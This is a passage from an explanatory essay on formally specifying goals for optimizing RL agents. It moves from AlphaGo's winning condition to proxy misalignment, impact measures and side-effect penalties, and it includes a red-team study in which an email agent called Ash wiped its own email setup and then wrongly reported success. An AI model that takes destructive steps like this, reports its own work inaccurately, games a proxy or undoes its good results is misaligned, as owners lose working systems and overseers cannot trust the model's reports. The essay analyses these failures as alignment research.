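# Specifying the desired end state of an optimizing RL agent in formal terms

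## What a planning agent is given as its goal

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to a high score. Someone has to write the rule that produces the score. This is easy for a board game, because the rules already define who wins. Nobody has written such a rule for most of what people want done in the physical and social world, and a capable agent may satisfy a poor rule in ways its author would object to. Specifying a desired end state formally means writing, in logic or mathematics, a condition that is true of the outcomes people want and false of all others, so that an agent can search for actions that lead to a wanted outcome.

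The best-known success is AlphaGo, which the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to hold more of the grid than the other. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap.

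### How AlphaGo chooses a move

A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search every continuation. AlphaGo searches a small part of them, using neural networks that DeepMind trained beforehand. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo's components.

The policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. It learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions played on an online Go server, and it predicted the human's move in 57% of new positions. DeepMind then trained a copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The copy received a reward of zero for every move until the game ended, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. After this training, it beat the original in more than 80% of games.

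The value network takes a position and returns one number between −1 and +1, an estimate of the final result. Its training data consists of one position and the final result from each of about 30 million games that the stronger policy network played against itself. A crude rollout policy picks a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

When it is AlphaGo's turn, the program builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position by repeating four steps:

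1. It follows moves down the tree. At each position s it takes the move a with the highest Q(s, a) + u(s, a). Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through this move. The bonus u is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N counts earlier visits. A plausible move that the search has hardly tried gets a large bonus, which shrinks with each visit.
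2. At the edge of the tree it reaches a leaf, a position whose continuations it has not yet explored. It may add these to the tree, with probabilities from the policy network.
3. It evaluates the leaf in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v. The rollout policy plays both sides to the end of the game, and the program scores the final board by the rules, which gives a result z of +1 or −1. The leaf's value is V = (1 − λ)v + λz, and DeepMind set λ to 0.5, so each counts for half.
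4. It updates Q and N for every move on the path.

When the search stops, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most often.

The goal of winning enters AlphaGo's search only through the game's final result, which scores the rollouts and which the value network learned to predict. The network that suggests moves to the search was trained to imitate humans rather than to win. It worked better in this role than a stronger copy trained to win, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

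That result and the rules are enough, in principle, to settle the best move in every position. Write f(s, a) for the position after move a in position s. The exact value of a position for the player to move is then

v*(s) = the final result, if the game is over in s; otherwise the maximum over all legal moves a of −v*(f(s, a)).

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. With unlimited time, a computer could work this out for the whole game without a neural network. The networks approximate an answer that the definition of winning fixed before training began.

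### The winning condition written out

Tromp and Taylor, in *The game of Go*, reduce the game to ten rules, precise enough that the page also gives them as a short computer program. Their scoring rule depends on one notion. An empty point "reaches" black if a path of adjacent empty points leads from it to a black stone, and likewise for white. For a final board c:

- black(c) = the number of black stones, plus the number of empty points that reach black and do not reach white
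- white(c) = the number of white stones, plus the number of empty points that reach white and do not reach black
- BlackWins(c) is true if and only if black(c) > white(c) + 7.5

Go players call this area scoring. The 7.5 points are the komi, which compensates White for moving second, and AlphaGo used the same value. The half point rules out a tie. If all 361 points on the board belong to one side or the other, Black needs 185 to win, since a Black total of 184 loses by half a point.

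BlackWins is a goal predicate, a formal condition that is true or false of each world state or history. The set of states or histories that satisfy it is huge, and the predicate does not distinguish between them. AlphaGo won its first formal game against Fan Hui by 2.5 points and the other four by resignation, and each win counts as +1. An agent meant to seek elegant or crushing wins as well would need a different goal definition.

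Even in Go, the formal condition differs slightly from what people do. Human players usually stop early and agree which stones are dead, meaning that the opponent could certainly capture them. A program playing itself has nobody to agree with, so DeepMind used Tromp and Taylor's scoring in training and search for AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without any human games, and kept Chinese rules for tournament games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* explains that human scores are "not well-defined" if the game stops before the borders are settled. Matching human custom more closely can require extra rules, as in KataGo, another strong Go program. Under area scoring, the game ends and the program counts the board. Under territory scoring, the Japanese custom of counting surrounded space and captured stones, KataGo's rules add two "cleanup phases" before the count. The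 two methods nearly always agree on the winner, so the choice between them matters little, but someone formalizing a looser human practice can't assume that the alternatives will agree so closely.

### Why this definition works

The definition relies on several features of Go. The program has the complete state of the game. It also has the rules, which don't change, so it can compute exactly what position follows from any sequence of moves. Every game ends after two passes in a row or, in AlphaGo Zero's training, after 722 moves at the latest. A short program can then compute the winner from the final board.

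The last feature, which is easier to overlook, is that nothing of value lies outside the board. Taylor notes in his comments on the rules that tournaments need further rules for clocks, physical disturbances, ambiguous placements and unfair advice, which he calls, borrowing from Barry Phease, "rules about playing the game". He leaves them all out. Human players need them because a human can knock the board or get help from a friend, but AlphaGo can only place a stone, pass or resign. BlackWins contains no clause against distracting the opponent, and it needs none, because no sequence of AlphaGo's moves does that. The definition is therefore safe partly because the agent's actions are so limited. If the agent had a robot arm and an internet connection, the same formula would omit much that the goal would need to specify.

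### MuZero: a learned model and a supplied result

DeepMind later showed that a planner does not need to be given the rules in advance. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, point out that planners which depend on game rules or an accurate simulator cannot be applied directly to robotics, industrial control or intelligent assistants. Their program, MuZero, learns a world model, the part of an agent that predicts what follows from its actions. One function turns the observations so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state. MuZero searches over these hidden states instead of board positions. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given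 the rules, at chess and shogi, and slightly outperformed it at Go.

MuZero makes predictions with a learned model instead of the game's rules, but the rules still determine its goal. At the last step of each game, the environment gives a reward of −1, 0 or +1 for a loss, a draw or a win, and MuZero learns to predict that number.

From AlphaGo to MuZero, the search depends less directly on the rules' definition of winning and more on learned estimates. In AlphaGo, half of each leaf's value comes from a rollout, a game played to the end and scored under the rules. AlphaGo Zero has no rollouts, so it uses the rules to score only simulations that reach the end of a game and uses the network's estimate for the rest. MuZero's search uses the network's prediction everywhere, even at positions where the game is already over. It therefore maximizes a learned forecast of the result, and the definition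 of winning affects the search only through training.

A designer could not easily fix this by writing BlackWins into MuZero's search, because MuZero's training doesn't require the hidden state to match the true state of the game or to have any particular meaning. To count black stones, the designer would first have to find out which numbers in the hidden state, if any, represent them.

### The basic terms

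The vocabulary of reinforcement learning applies to goals of every kind, and Go supplies a simple case of each term.

| Term | Meaning | In Go |
|---|---|---|
| State | A complete description of the environment at one moment, as the agent's model represents it | The stones on the board, whose turn it is, whether the last turn was a pass, and the earlier boards |
| Trajectory, or history | The sequence of states and actions from start to end | The record of a whole game |
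| Markov decision process (MDP) | The standard model of an environment: states, actions, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action | The game as one player meets it, if the opponent always plays by the same policy |
| Policy | A rule that gives each action a probability in each state | The policy network's output |
| Reward function | A rule that gives the agent a number at each step | 0 until the game ends, then +1 or −1 |
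| Return | The sum of rewards from some step onward, usually with less weight on later ones | The final result |
| Utility function | A rule that scores whole outcomes or histories, and that a planner maximizes in expectation | +1 for every won game, −1 for every lost one |
| Value function | The agent's learned estimate of the future reward obtainable from a state | The value network's output |

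The state includes earlier boards because Tromp and Taylor's rules forbid a move that recreates one, so two games can have the same stones on the board but different legal moves. Without this history, the next state would not depend only on the current state and action, as the definition of an MDP requires.

The return from step t is usually written G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow and γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. MuZero uses γ = 1 for board games, where every reward except the last is zero, so the return is the result of the game. It uses γ = 0.997 for Atari video games, where points arrive throughout play, so a point 1,000 steps away counts about 5% as much as a point now. A discount below 1 affects the agent's goal because a small gain soon can be worth more than a large one later.

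With results of +1 and −1, an expected result of v corresponds to a winning probability of (1 + v)/2, so maximizing the expected result is the same as maximizing the probability that the goal predicate is true. AlphaGo resigns when its best move has a value below −0.8, which corresponds to a winning probability below 10%. In Go, the reward function, utility function and goal predicate all carry the same information, so people who discuss game-playing programs can use the terms interchangeably.

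Outside Go, it matters whether the goal is given as a reward function, a utility function or a goal predicate. If a reward function rewards intermediate steps, an agent can collect that reward without ever reaching the outcome it was supposed to encourage. A utility function scores the whole history and can rank outcomes by degree. A goal predicate only sorts outcomes into two classes, so a planner with nothing else to go on will sacrifice anything, which in Go means only stones, for a slightly higher chance of reaching the right class.

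### Three questions about any formal goal

A formal goal can fail in three separate ways:

1. Does the definition say what people want? An exact formula may describe the wrong outcome.
2. Do its terms attach to the world? A formula about patients or houses has to connect with whatever in the agent's model stands for patients or houses.
3. Does the trained agent pursue it? Training on a definition may produce an agent that acts on something else.

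In Go, it is easy to say what people want, because the rules define winning. It is also easy to connect the terms of that goal to what they refer to, because the array of stones in the computer's memory is the game. A robot that had to read a wooden board through a camera would have trouble with a stone lying between two points, and Taylor lists "ambiguous placements" among the matters for tournament officials.

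Even here, it is less clear whether the agent pursues the goal. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to play against KataGo and won more than 97% of games when it ran at superhuman settings. The programs won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well, and the weakness persisted after KataGo had trained against the attack. KataGo's learned judgement departed from the definition of winning in positions that ordinary play seldom produces, although the definition itself was correct.

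The essay *My decomposition of the alignment problem* considers agents with three parts: a world model, a general search procedure that accepts any goal and returns a plan, and a "targeting process" that turns variables in the world model into the goal for the search. AlphaGo fits this fairly well, with the rules as world model, the tree search as search procedure and the count of the final board as target. The essay treats defining an objective, rather than optimizing for it, as the main difficulty. That difficulty includes both the content of the definition and how its terms correspond to things in the world. The essay says less about whether the trained agent pursues the goal. An agent that accepts any target its designers set would do so, but it is uncertain whether training produces such an agent.

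### A goal outside games

These questions matter in practice today. Developers train current language models partly by reinforcement learning on results that a program can check, such as answers to mathematics problems or whether code passes its tests. Some researchers also expect agents that resemble AlphaGo more closely. David Silver, who had a central role in AlphaGo and MuZero, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he considers language models limited because they build on human knowledge, and he is betting on agents that learn from their own experience, an approach he set out with Richard Sutton in 2025. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, values the company at $5 billion and describes its aim as superintelligence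 by the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still see much potential in language models. Silver's approach may fail, but if it succeeds, somebody will have to specify the goals of the resulting agents.

If a hospital gives a planning agent the goal "cure this patient", some of the features that made winning at Go definable are missing. Whether a capable optimizer can safely pursue a formal definition of this goal, or of any goal outside games, depends on which features are missing and what could replace them.

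A medical planning agent has no fixed, known rules to work from, because we only partly understand disease. It could use a learned world model instead, as MuZero did. But AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, and a hospital can't return a patient to an earlier condition to try a different treatment. The model will contain errors, and an agent that searches hard for a plan with a good predicted result will tend to find plans for which the prediction is too optimistic.

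Cancer treatment has no definite end point, because a cancer can return after ten years. The hospital might set a date and ask for "no sign of disease five years after treatment". This gives the planner a definite goal, but a relapse in the sixth year would not count against its plan.

No program can take a patient as input and return "cured" or "not cured". Scans, blood tests and a doctor's verdict can serve as proxies, but each will sometimes indicate a cure when the patient is still ill. An agent optimizing for that result will rank this outcome as highly as a real cure.

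The agent's actions in a hospital can also affect things its goal doesn't mention. A treatment might remove the patient's memory along with the tumour, or use up blood that other patients need. The agent's designers could add these things to the goal's definition one by one, limit what the agent may do and change, or define the goal by what the patient and the doctors would approve if they understood the consequences. With the last option, the designers would have to define approval instead of much of the outcome.

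A medical agent also lacks a complete description of the patient's state. A Go program can list the contents of all 361 points on the board, but no doctor or machine can list the position of every cell in a human body. Nobody who wants the patient cured has a particular arrangement of cells in mind either. A definition of "cured" therefore has to be a partial description that fits a very large set of bodily states, and the agent is free to choose any of them.

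## Exact configurations and partial descriptions of the world

A designer can give a planner its goal as a single configuration, which fixes every variable in the world state, or as a predicate that many states satisfy. A single configuration works for some puzzles, such as the Rubik's cube. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 positions, only one of them solved, so a program can store that position and search for turns that lead to it. The program can read every sticker, every sticker matters, and any move can be undone by turning the face back. Goals in the physical world rarely have any of these features.

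### Why an exact state makes a poor goal

Nobody knows the exact state they want, as with the hospital's patient. Copying a recorded state wouldn't help, because a record of the patient today includes the tumour, and a record of a healthy person describes someone else's body.

Even a known configuration would be almost impossible to reach. Suppose it fixes a million yes-or-no variables, and the agent gets each one right with probability 99.9%, independently. The chance of getting them all right is 0.999^1,000,000, which is less than 1 in 10^434. Some variables, such as positions and temperatures, are continuous, and a noisy process has zero probability of producing one exact value. Every plan then has zero probability of success, so the planner has no basis for choosing between them.

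An exact configuration also specifies many details that nobody cares about, such as where the dust lies and which way each chair in the ward faces. A nurse who moved a chair would undo the goal state, so the agent would have a reason to keep nurses out.

A designer could instead reward closeness to a target state s*, for example with the score −Σ wᵢ|sᵢ − sᵢ*|. The weights wᵢ then serve as a description of which variables matter and how much. If they are all equal, a hair out of place lowers the score as much as a surviving cancer cell does, so somebody has to decide how much each variable matters.

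In Go, a short description can replace a list too long to write down. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10^172. By Tromp's count, about 2 × 10^170 of them are legal. Fewer than half of these are wins for Black, since swapping the colours turns every win for Black into a loss. Every board with at least one black stone, at least one empty point and no white stones is legal, and Black wins it by 361 points to 0. There are 2^361 − 2 such boards, or about 4.7 × 10^108. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so nobody could list every winning board, but BlackWins specifies them all in a few lines of code.

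A partial description is shorter than an exact configuration, but it leaves many states possible. If the world has n yes-or-no variables and the goal fixes k of them, 2^(n−k) states satisfy the goal equally well. With 100 variables and 10 of them fixed, that is 2^90, or about 10^27 states. Fixing each further variable halves the number but makes the goal harder to reach.

The agent's freedom to choose among these states is dangerous when they differ in variables that the agent can use to reach its goal. A robot that fetches coffee satisfies its goal whether or not it leaves a tap running, but this freedom is harmless because the robot has no reason to touch the tap.

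### When optimization damages what the goal leaves out

The argument that an optimizer will push unmentioned variables to bad extremes has five premises:

1. People care about more things than the goal mentions.
2. These things compete for limited resources, such as time, money, space or attention. Past some point, the agent can get more of one only by giving up some of another.
3. The goal always gives a higher score for more of what it mentions, and no credit for the rest.
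4. The agent is capable enough to find the exchanges that raise its score, and it keeps making them.
5. The things that the goal leaves out can fall low enough to outweigh the gains.

If all five hold, the agent keeps trading away what the goal leaves out, and people end up worse off than if it had stopped earlier or never started.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this argument into a theorem. In its model, the state of the world s is a list of L numbers, called attributes. People's true utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so raising one leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute i has a lower limit bᵢ. The agent receives a proxy utility that depends on only J < L of the attributes and rises with each of them. From a starting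 state, the agent gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows, or keeps raising the proxy without limit.

Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lower limit. If one of them were above its limit, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

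That may not matter if the lower limits are tolerable. By the main theorem, the damage has no bound when, for every utility level u, the possible states with a utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If and only if this condition holds, any incomplete proxy eventually drives true utility down to u or lower, however low u is, as long as an unmentioned attribute has a low enough limit. The result doesn't depend on which attributes the designer chose or which algorithm the agent uses.

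The paper illustrates the model with a service that recommends content. People care about four attributes: advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). True utility is A + B + C + D, and because attention is limited, A² + B² + C² + D² cannot exceed 100. The designers can measure A and B more easily, so they tell the system to maximize A + B. Suppose the service starts with A = B = 1 and C = D = 7.

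| Stage | A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy, A + B | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The incomplete goal helps at first because the service had too little of A and B. The damage comes late and quickly, with the last step raising the proxy by 1% and lowering people's true utility by almost 2 points.

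In this example the loss is limited because no attribute falls below zero. The loss has no limit if attributes can fall indefinitely and each further decrease lowers utility by more. For example, two attributes might satisfy x + y ≤ 0, with a true utility of −e^(−x) − e^(−y). At x = y = 0, utility is −2. An agent that maximizes x lowers y by the same amount, so utility is about −148 when x reaches 5 and about −22,000 when x reaches 10.

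The model assumes that lowering any attribute always frees room for the others, and the argument fails when this is false. The unmentioned attributes may not compete with the mentioned ones. For example, an agent that sorts a library's catalogue gains nothing from changing the heating. The unmentioned attributes may even support the mentioned ones. A planner that maximizes a patient's survival has to keep the heart beating, even if the goal doesn't mention the heart.

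Trading one attribute for another may also leave true utility unchanged indefinitely. If true utility in the two-attribute example were x + y, trading them one for one would keep it at zero forever. A yes-or-no goal doesn't fit the third premise because its score stops rising once the answer is yes, although an agent that maximizes the probability of yes may still use more and more resources to become more certain. The theorem therefore supports a narrower warning than people sometimes draw from it, about a capable agent that maximizes an open-ended quantity in a world where the things people value draw on the same resources.

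Mentioning more attributes doesn't always help either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an environment with a terminal goal, valuable in itself, and an instrumental goal, useful only as a step towards it. An agent that moves on to the terminal goal receives a large reward but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the designer rewards the instrumental goal even slightly, an agent that maximizes its average reward does better by staying at the instrumental goal. A designer who adds "the patient keeps her appointments" to the goal of a cure risks the same mistake.

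### The outcome pump

The theorem assumes that somebody has already listed the attributes people care about. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers a thought experiment about how long that list would be. He imagines a mindless device called the outcome pump, which contains a small time machine. The user assigns each possible future a probability that the device will reset time and let events run again, so futures with a high reset probability become rare. If the user sets the reset probability for a fair coin at 99% for heads and 1% for tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

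The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device does not accept English, but it has a scanner and can recognize patterns. The user identifies her from a photograph and makes the reset probability fall as her distance from the centre of the building increases. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The device also has a regret button, and it makes any future in which the user presses that button extremely unlikely. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him.

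If the user excludes explosions, the mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user could exclude that too, but would still have to say how being rescued with burns compares with being rescued unhurt, whether the family dog may die to save her, and what to do if her foot is trapped under a beam. Each addition records another of the user's judgements, and the goal becomes a table of them. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He accepts that human values have a finite description but denies that it is small.

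The user's wording of the goal caused part of the disaster. Distance has no upper limit, so an explosion scores higher than a rescue, as the third premise of the theorem requires. Suppose the user had asked only that the mother be outside, and the device reset every other future. The remaining futures would keep their original relative probabilities. Firefighters might carry her out in most of them, but she would still fall from a window in some. A planner is less safe than the pump here, because it searches for the plan most likely to get her outside, however rarely people ordinarily leave buildings that way.

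Yudkowsky's conclusion is too strong for agents with limited powers. BlackWins is far smaller than human morality, yet it is safe for a program that can only place stones. He allows for this by excluding genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". His conclusion is better supported for a powerful agent in the open world, because nobody can foresee which of their values a new plan will affect.

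In May 2024 he added a note to correct a common misreading of the essay. His point is about how much information the agent's goal has to contain, and he does not argue that an AI would be unable to understand or predict human values. A system that can predict a person's objection to the explosion will still choose the explosion if its goal gives no weight to that objection.

### Two strawberries on a plate

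In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) describes a much smaller task, which he credits to Yudkowsky. An AI must put two strawberries that are identical at the cellular but not the molecular level on a plate, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell is far beyond present technology, so the task requires a very capable agent. Success would show that its designers can direct such an agent at a particular outcome, and that it leaves the rest of the world alone.

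The positive half of the task is a partial description, which a designer might write as

∃x, y: x ≠ y, Strawberry(x), Strawberry(y), OnPlate(x), OnPlate(y), Cells(x) = Cells(y),

where Cells(x) is the arrangement of x's cells by type and position. The formula doesn't specify any particular strawberry. It requires a match between two of them and leaves every molecule free, whereas a molecular match would be almost as hopeless as an exact configuration. It also leaves some questions open. Critics doubt that "identical at the cellular level" has a clear scientific meaning, and a designer would have to decide how far two cells may differ in size or shape. What "strawberry" picks out in the agent's model is a separate problem.

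"Do nothing else" is harder to specify. Critics point out that the agent has to get the atoms from somewhere, use energy, and probably invent new technology. All of these change the world, so the instruction, read literally, makes the task impossible. Defenders reply that it means the agent shouldn't steer or directly disturb the large-scale state of the world. People could put all the materials in a room or, if necessary, a football stadium, and ask the agent to keep its effects inside. That condition can be satisfied, but somebody still has to define "large-scale". The heat from the agent's computers presumably doesn't count, but a new technique for copying living tissue might change medicine even if no atom left the stadium.

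Critics also object that the strawberry task is unnatural. Nobody has ever wanted to duplicate one strawberry and nothing more, and some researchers expect a trained agent to have many drives that keep operating after the first strawberry. An agent that cared about people might fail the task for a good reason, since almost two people die every second and the task would require it to do nothing to help. They think the task may be harder than building a safe and useful AI. These critics would rather study goals that minds are known to have, such as caring about dogs, or ordinary chores such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Defenders answer that a fairly simple robot can make coffee under human supervision, so success at that chore would be little evidence about powerful agents.

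The objection matters more for training an agent than for defining its goal. Even if the strawberry example is odd, the hospital's planner needs a clause with the same function. It must cure the patient without changing the rest of the ward, the city or the patient's mind in ways nobody asked for.

### "Leave everything else as it was"

In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, such a clause removes the danger, because if the agent keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, any gain in a suitable proxy is an equal gain in true utility. But the clause can prevent all progress. In the recommendation example, holding C and D at 7 limits A² + B² to at most 2, and the starting point already has the highest A + B within that limit. True utility therefore stays at 16, although 20 was possible.

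The paper's alternative is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the agent wastes resources, because the agent could destroy a large amount of an attribute missing from the proxy for a tiny gain before anyone reacts. If the agent only gives things up in exchange for gains in its proxy, people can increase their utility by including the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the gain in utility per unit of resource used. In the example, these are A and B at the start, and people should stop or change the goal when all four attributes reach 5. The method works only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react and never obstructs a change of goal.

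Formally stating that "everything else stays the same" has been difficult in AI for decades. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a version of this difficulty, now known as the frame problem. Suppose a logical description of a robot's actions includes the rule that painting a box makes it red. This rule doesn't determine where the box is afterwards, because painting might also move it. The programmer has to add another rule that painting leaves position unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, the description could need nearly 100,000 rules of this kind.

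Logicians later found shorter forms, which need about one rule per property. A property holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it held before and the action did not make it false:

F(after) ↔ MadeTrue(F) ∨ (F(before) ∧ ¬MadeFalse(F))

This solves much of the problem of predicting what an action leaves unchanged, and a learned world model can make such predictions without written rules. But neither determines which changes the agent should avoid. A robot may correctly predict that its path will break a vase and still take that path, because its goal contains nothing about vases.

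Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, relate side effects to the frame problem and look for a general way to discourage them. A strict rule against irreversible change would be too rigid, because a cook can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. They subtract a penalty from the reward instead. At each step the agent receives

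r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the reward for the task, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state departs from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent walks around a vase to avoid the penalty, which costs it only a few steps, but still breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty. Researchers call penalties of this kind impact measures.

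#### Choosing a baseline

| Baseline | The state it uses for comparison | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Interference: the agent prevents changes that it didn't cause |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | Offsetting: the agent undoes its own good results |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its last action | It misses delayed effects, unless the agent also compares what would happen next |

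Krakovna and colleagues test for the first two failures in gridworlds, which are simulated environments made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. The starting state can't be reached again once the customer eats the sushi, so an agent with the starting-state baseline takes it off the belt. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it to destruction. The vase would break if the agent did nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the inaction baseline. The agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. The equivalent in a hospital would be to cure a dying patient, collect the reward and then reverse the cure.

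The stepwise baseline avoids this because it penalizes each action only once, at the same time as any reward for it. To catch delayed effects, the agent compares two predicted futures, one after its action and one after doing nothing, with no further action in either. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase breaks only in the first future, so the penalty applies before the vase actually breaks.

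This baseline also has drawbacks. Suppose an agent opens a door, and a draught will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty. If d counts every change, good or bad, the agent is penalized again for saving the vase. The baseline also assumes that doing nothing is harmless, which is false for an agent that is driving a car.

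#### Measuring the departure

A simple measure of departure is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. This gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible action, so an agent that has already broken one vase has nothing to lose by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead considers every state s in the set S of possible states and averages the loss of access:

d_RR(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

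R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y. In the simplest version, it is the highest probability of ever reaching y from x under any policy. The penalty is zero if the agent can reach every state at least as easily as it could from the baseline.

Suppose the state records only which of 100 vases are intact, so there are 2^100 states. With m vases left, the agent can reach 2^m states, and the penalty relative to a baseline of 100 intact vases is 1 − 2^(m−100). The penalty is 0.5 for breaking one vase, about 0.999 for breaking ten, and just under 1 for breaking all hundred. The measure increases with the damage, but it hardly distinguishes ten broken vases from a hundred.

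Turner and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Their method considers how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary reward functions. For N such functions, the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of type i that it could collect after taking action a, and a₀ is the action of doing nothing. The division puts the penalty on a standard scale when all rewards are positive, and λ determines how cautious the agent is. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring more power than the task requires.

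With one auxiliary reward per vase, this penalty grows in proportion to the number of vases broken. That works because someone chose rewards that mention vases, but impact measures were supposed to make such lists unnecessary. The choice may matter less than one might expect, since *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that randomly generated auxiliary rewards still produced cautious and effective behaviour in gridworlds. This is probably because an irreversible action reduces the agent's ability to achieve many different goals, including randomly generated ones.

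In the gridworlds of Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability and attainable utility, when combined with the stepwise baseline, both avoided interference, offsetting and insensitivity to the size of the damage. They describe avoiding these problems as a minimum and expect that there may be other bad incentives. A gridworld has few enough states for a program to calculate which states are reachable from each one. In a hospital, the agent would need a learned estimate of reachability, and it would search for plans that score well on that estimate.

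The penalty's weight, λ, is also difficult to set. If λ is too small, the agent ignores side effects, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes to adjust λ while the agent runs. It replaces the Q-values with scoring functions of any kind and uses conformal methods, which give statistical guarantees from a limited number of observations. The guarantee covers the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, so somebody still has to specify which outcomes are undesirable.

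Even with a well-chosen weight, the penalty conflicts with ambitious goals. A patient who survives will work, travel and perhaps have children, and compared with inaction, all of these count as the agent's effects. The penalty can't distinguish them from a damaged memory or a drained blood bank unless d already does.

### Side effects in current agents

Current AI agents mostly run on language models that follow written instructions, with no explicit penalty for side effects. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up several such agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives a language model memory, tools and messaging accounts. Each agent had its own email account and a virtual computer on which it could run commands. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

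One agent, Ash, ran on the language model Kimi K2.5. A researcher who was not its owner emailed it a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails. She kept pressing, and it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called "nuclear" in its messages. She approved, and confirmed when Ash asked again.

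Ash then wiped the email setup on its own computer and reported success. This had a large side effect, since Ash could no longer use email and its owner had to reinstall the software by hand. It also missed its goal, because the original message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The researcher could have taken the much smaller step of changing the password.

Shapira and colleagues compare this to the frame problem, because the agent failed to consider how its action would affect the rest of the system. The comparison fits only in part. Ash did wrongly predict that a local reset would remove the message, but it had also described the reset as drastic in its messages, which suggests that its larger failure was giving the damage too little weight. An attainable utility penalty would probably have captured the loss, since an agent without email can do less for most of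 its owner's purposes. Calculating the penalty would require estimating what the agent could still achieve after each possible command.

The case can't show how often agents do this, because Shapira and colleagues set out only to establish that such failures occur, and they tested early-stage software with people who were trying to break it. But it shows a weakness in asking for permission before a drastic step. Ash asked twice, but the person who approved was not the person who would lose the email account.

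## What formal languages can say about a goal

BlackWins and the strawberry formula both describe the world at the end of a task, but many goals don't fit this form. Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver a parcel to the pharmacy without entering the isolation ward. Whether it crosses the courtyard or cuts through the ward, the parcel ends up on the pharmacy counter with the robot beside it, so a goal predicate defined only on the final state can't distinguish the two trips. Other goals have no final state. A robot that monitors a patient's drip has to keep checking it, and no single check completes the job.

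A designer can state a goal as a logical condition on the whole history or as a reward for each step. Each of these languages can express goals that the other can't, but a designer can close many of these gaps by giving the agent more to remember or by using a more expressive language.

### Conditions on histories

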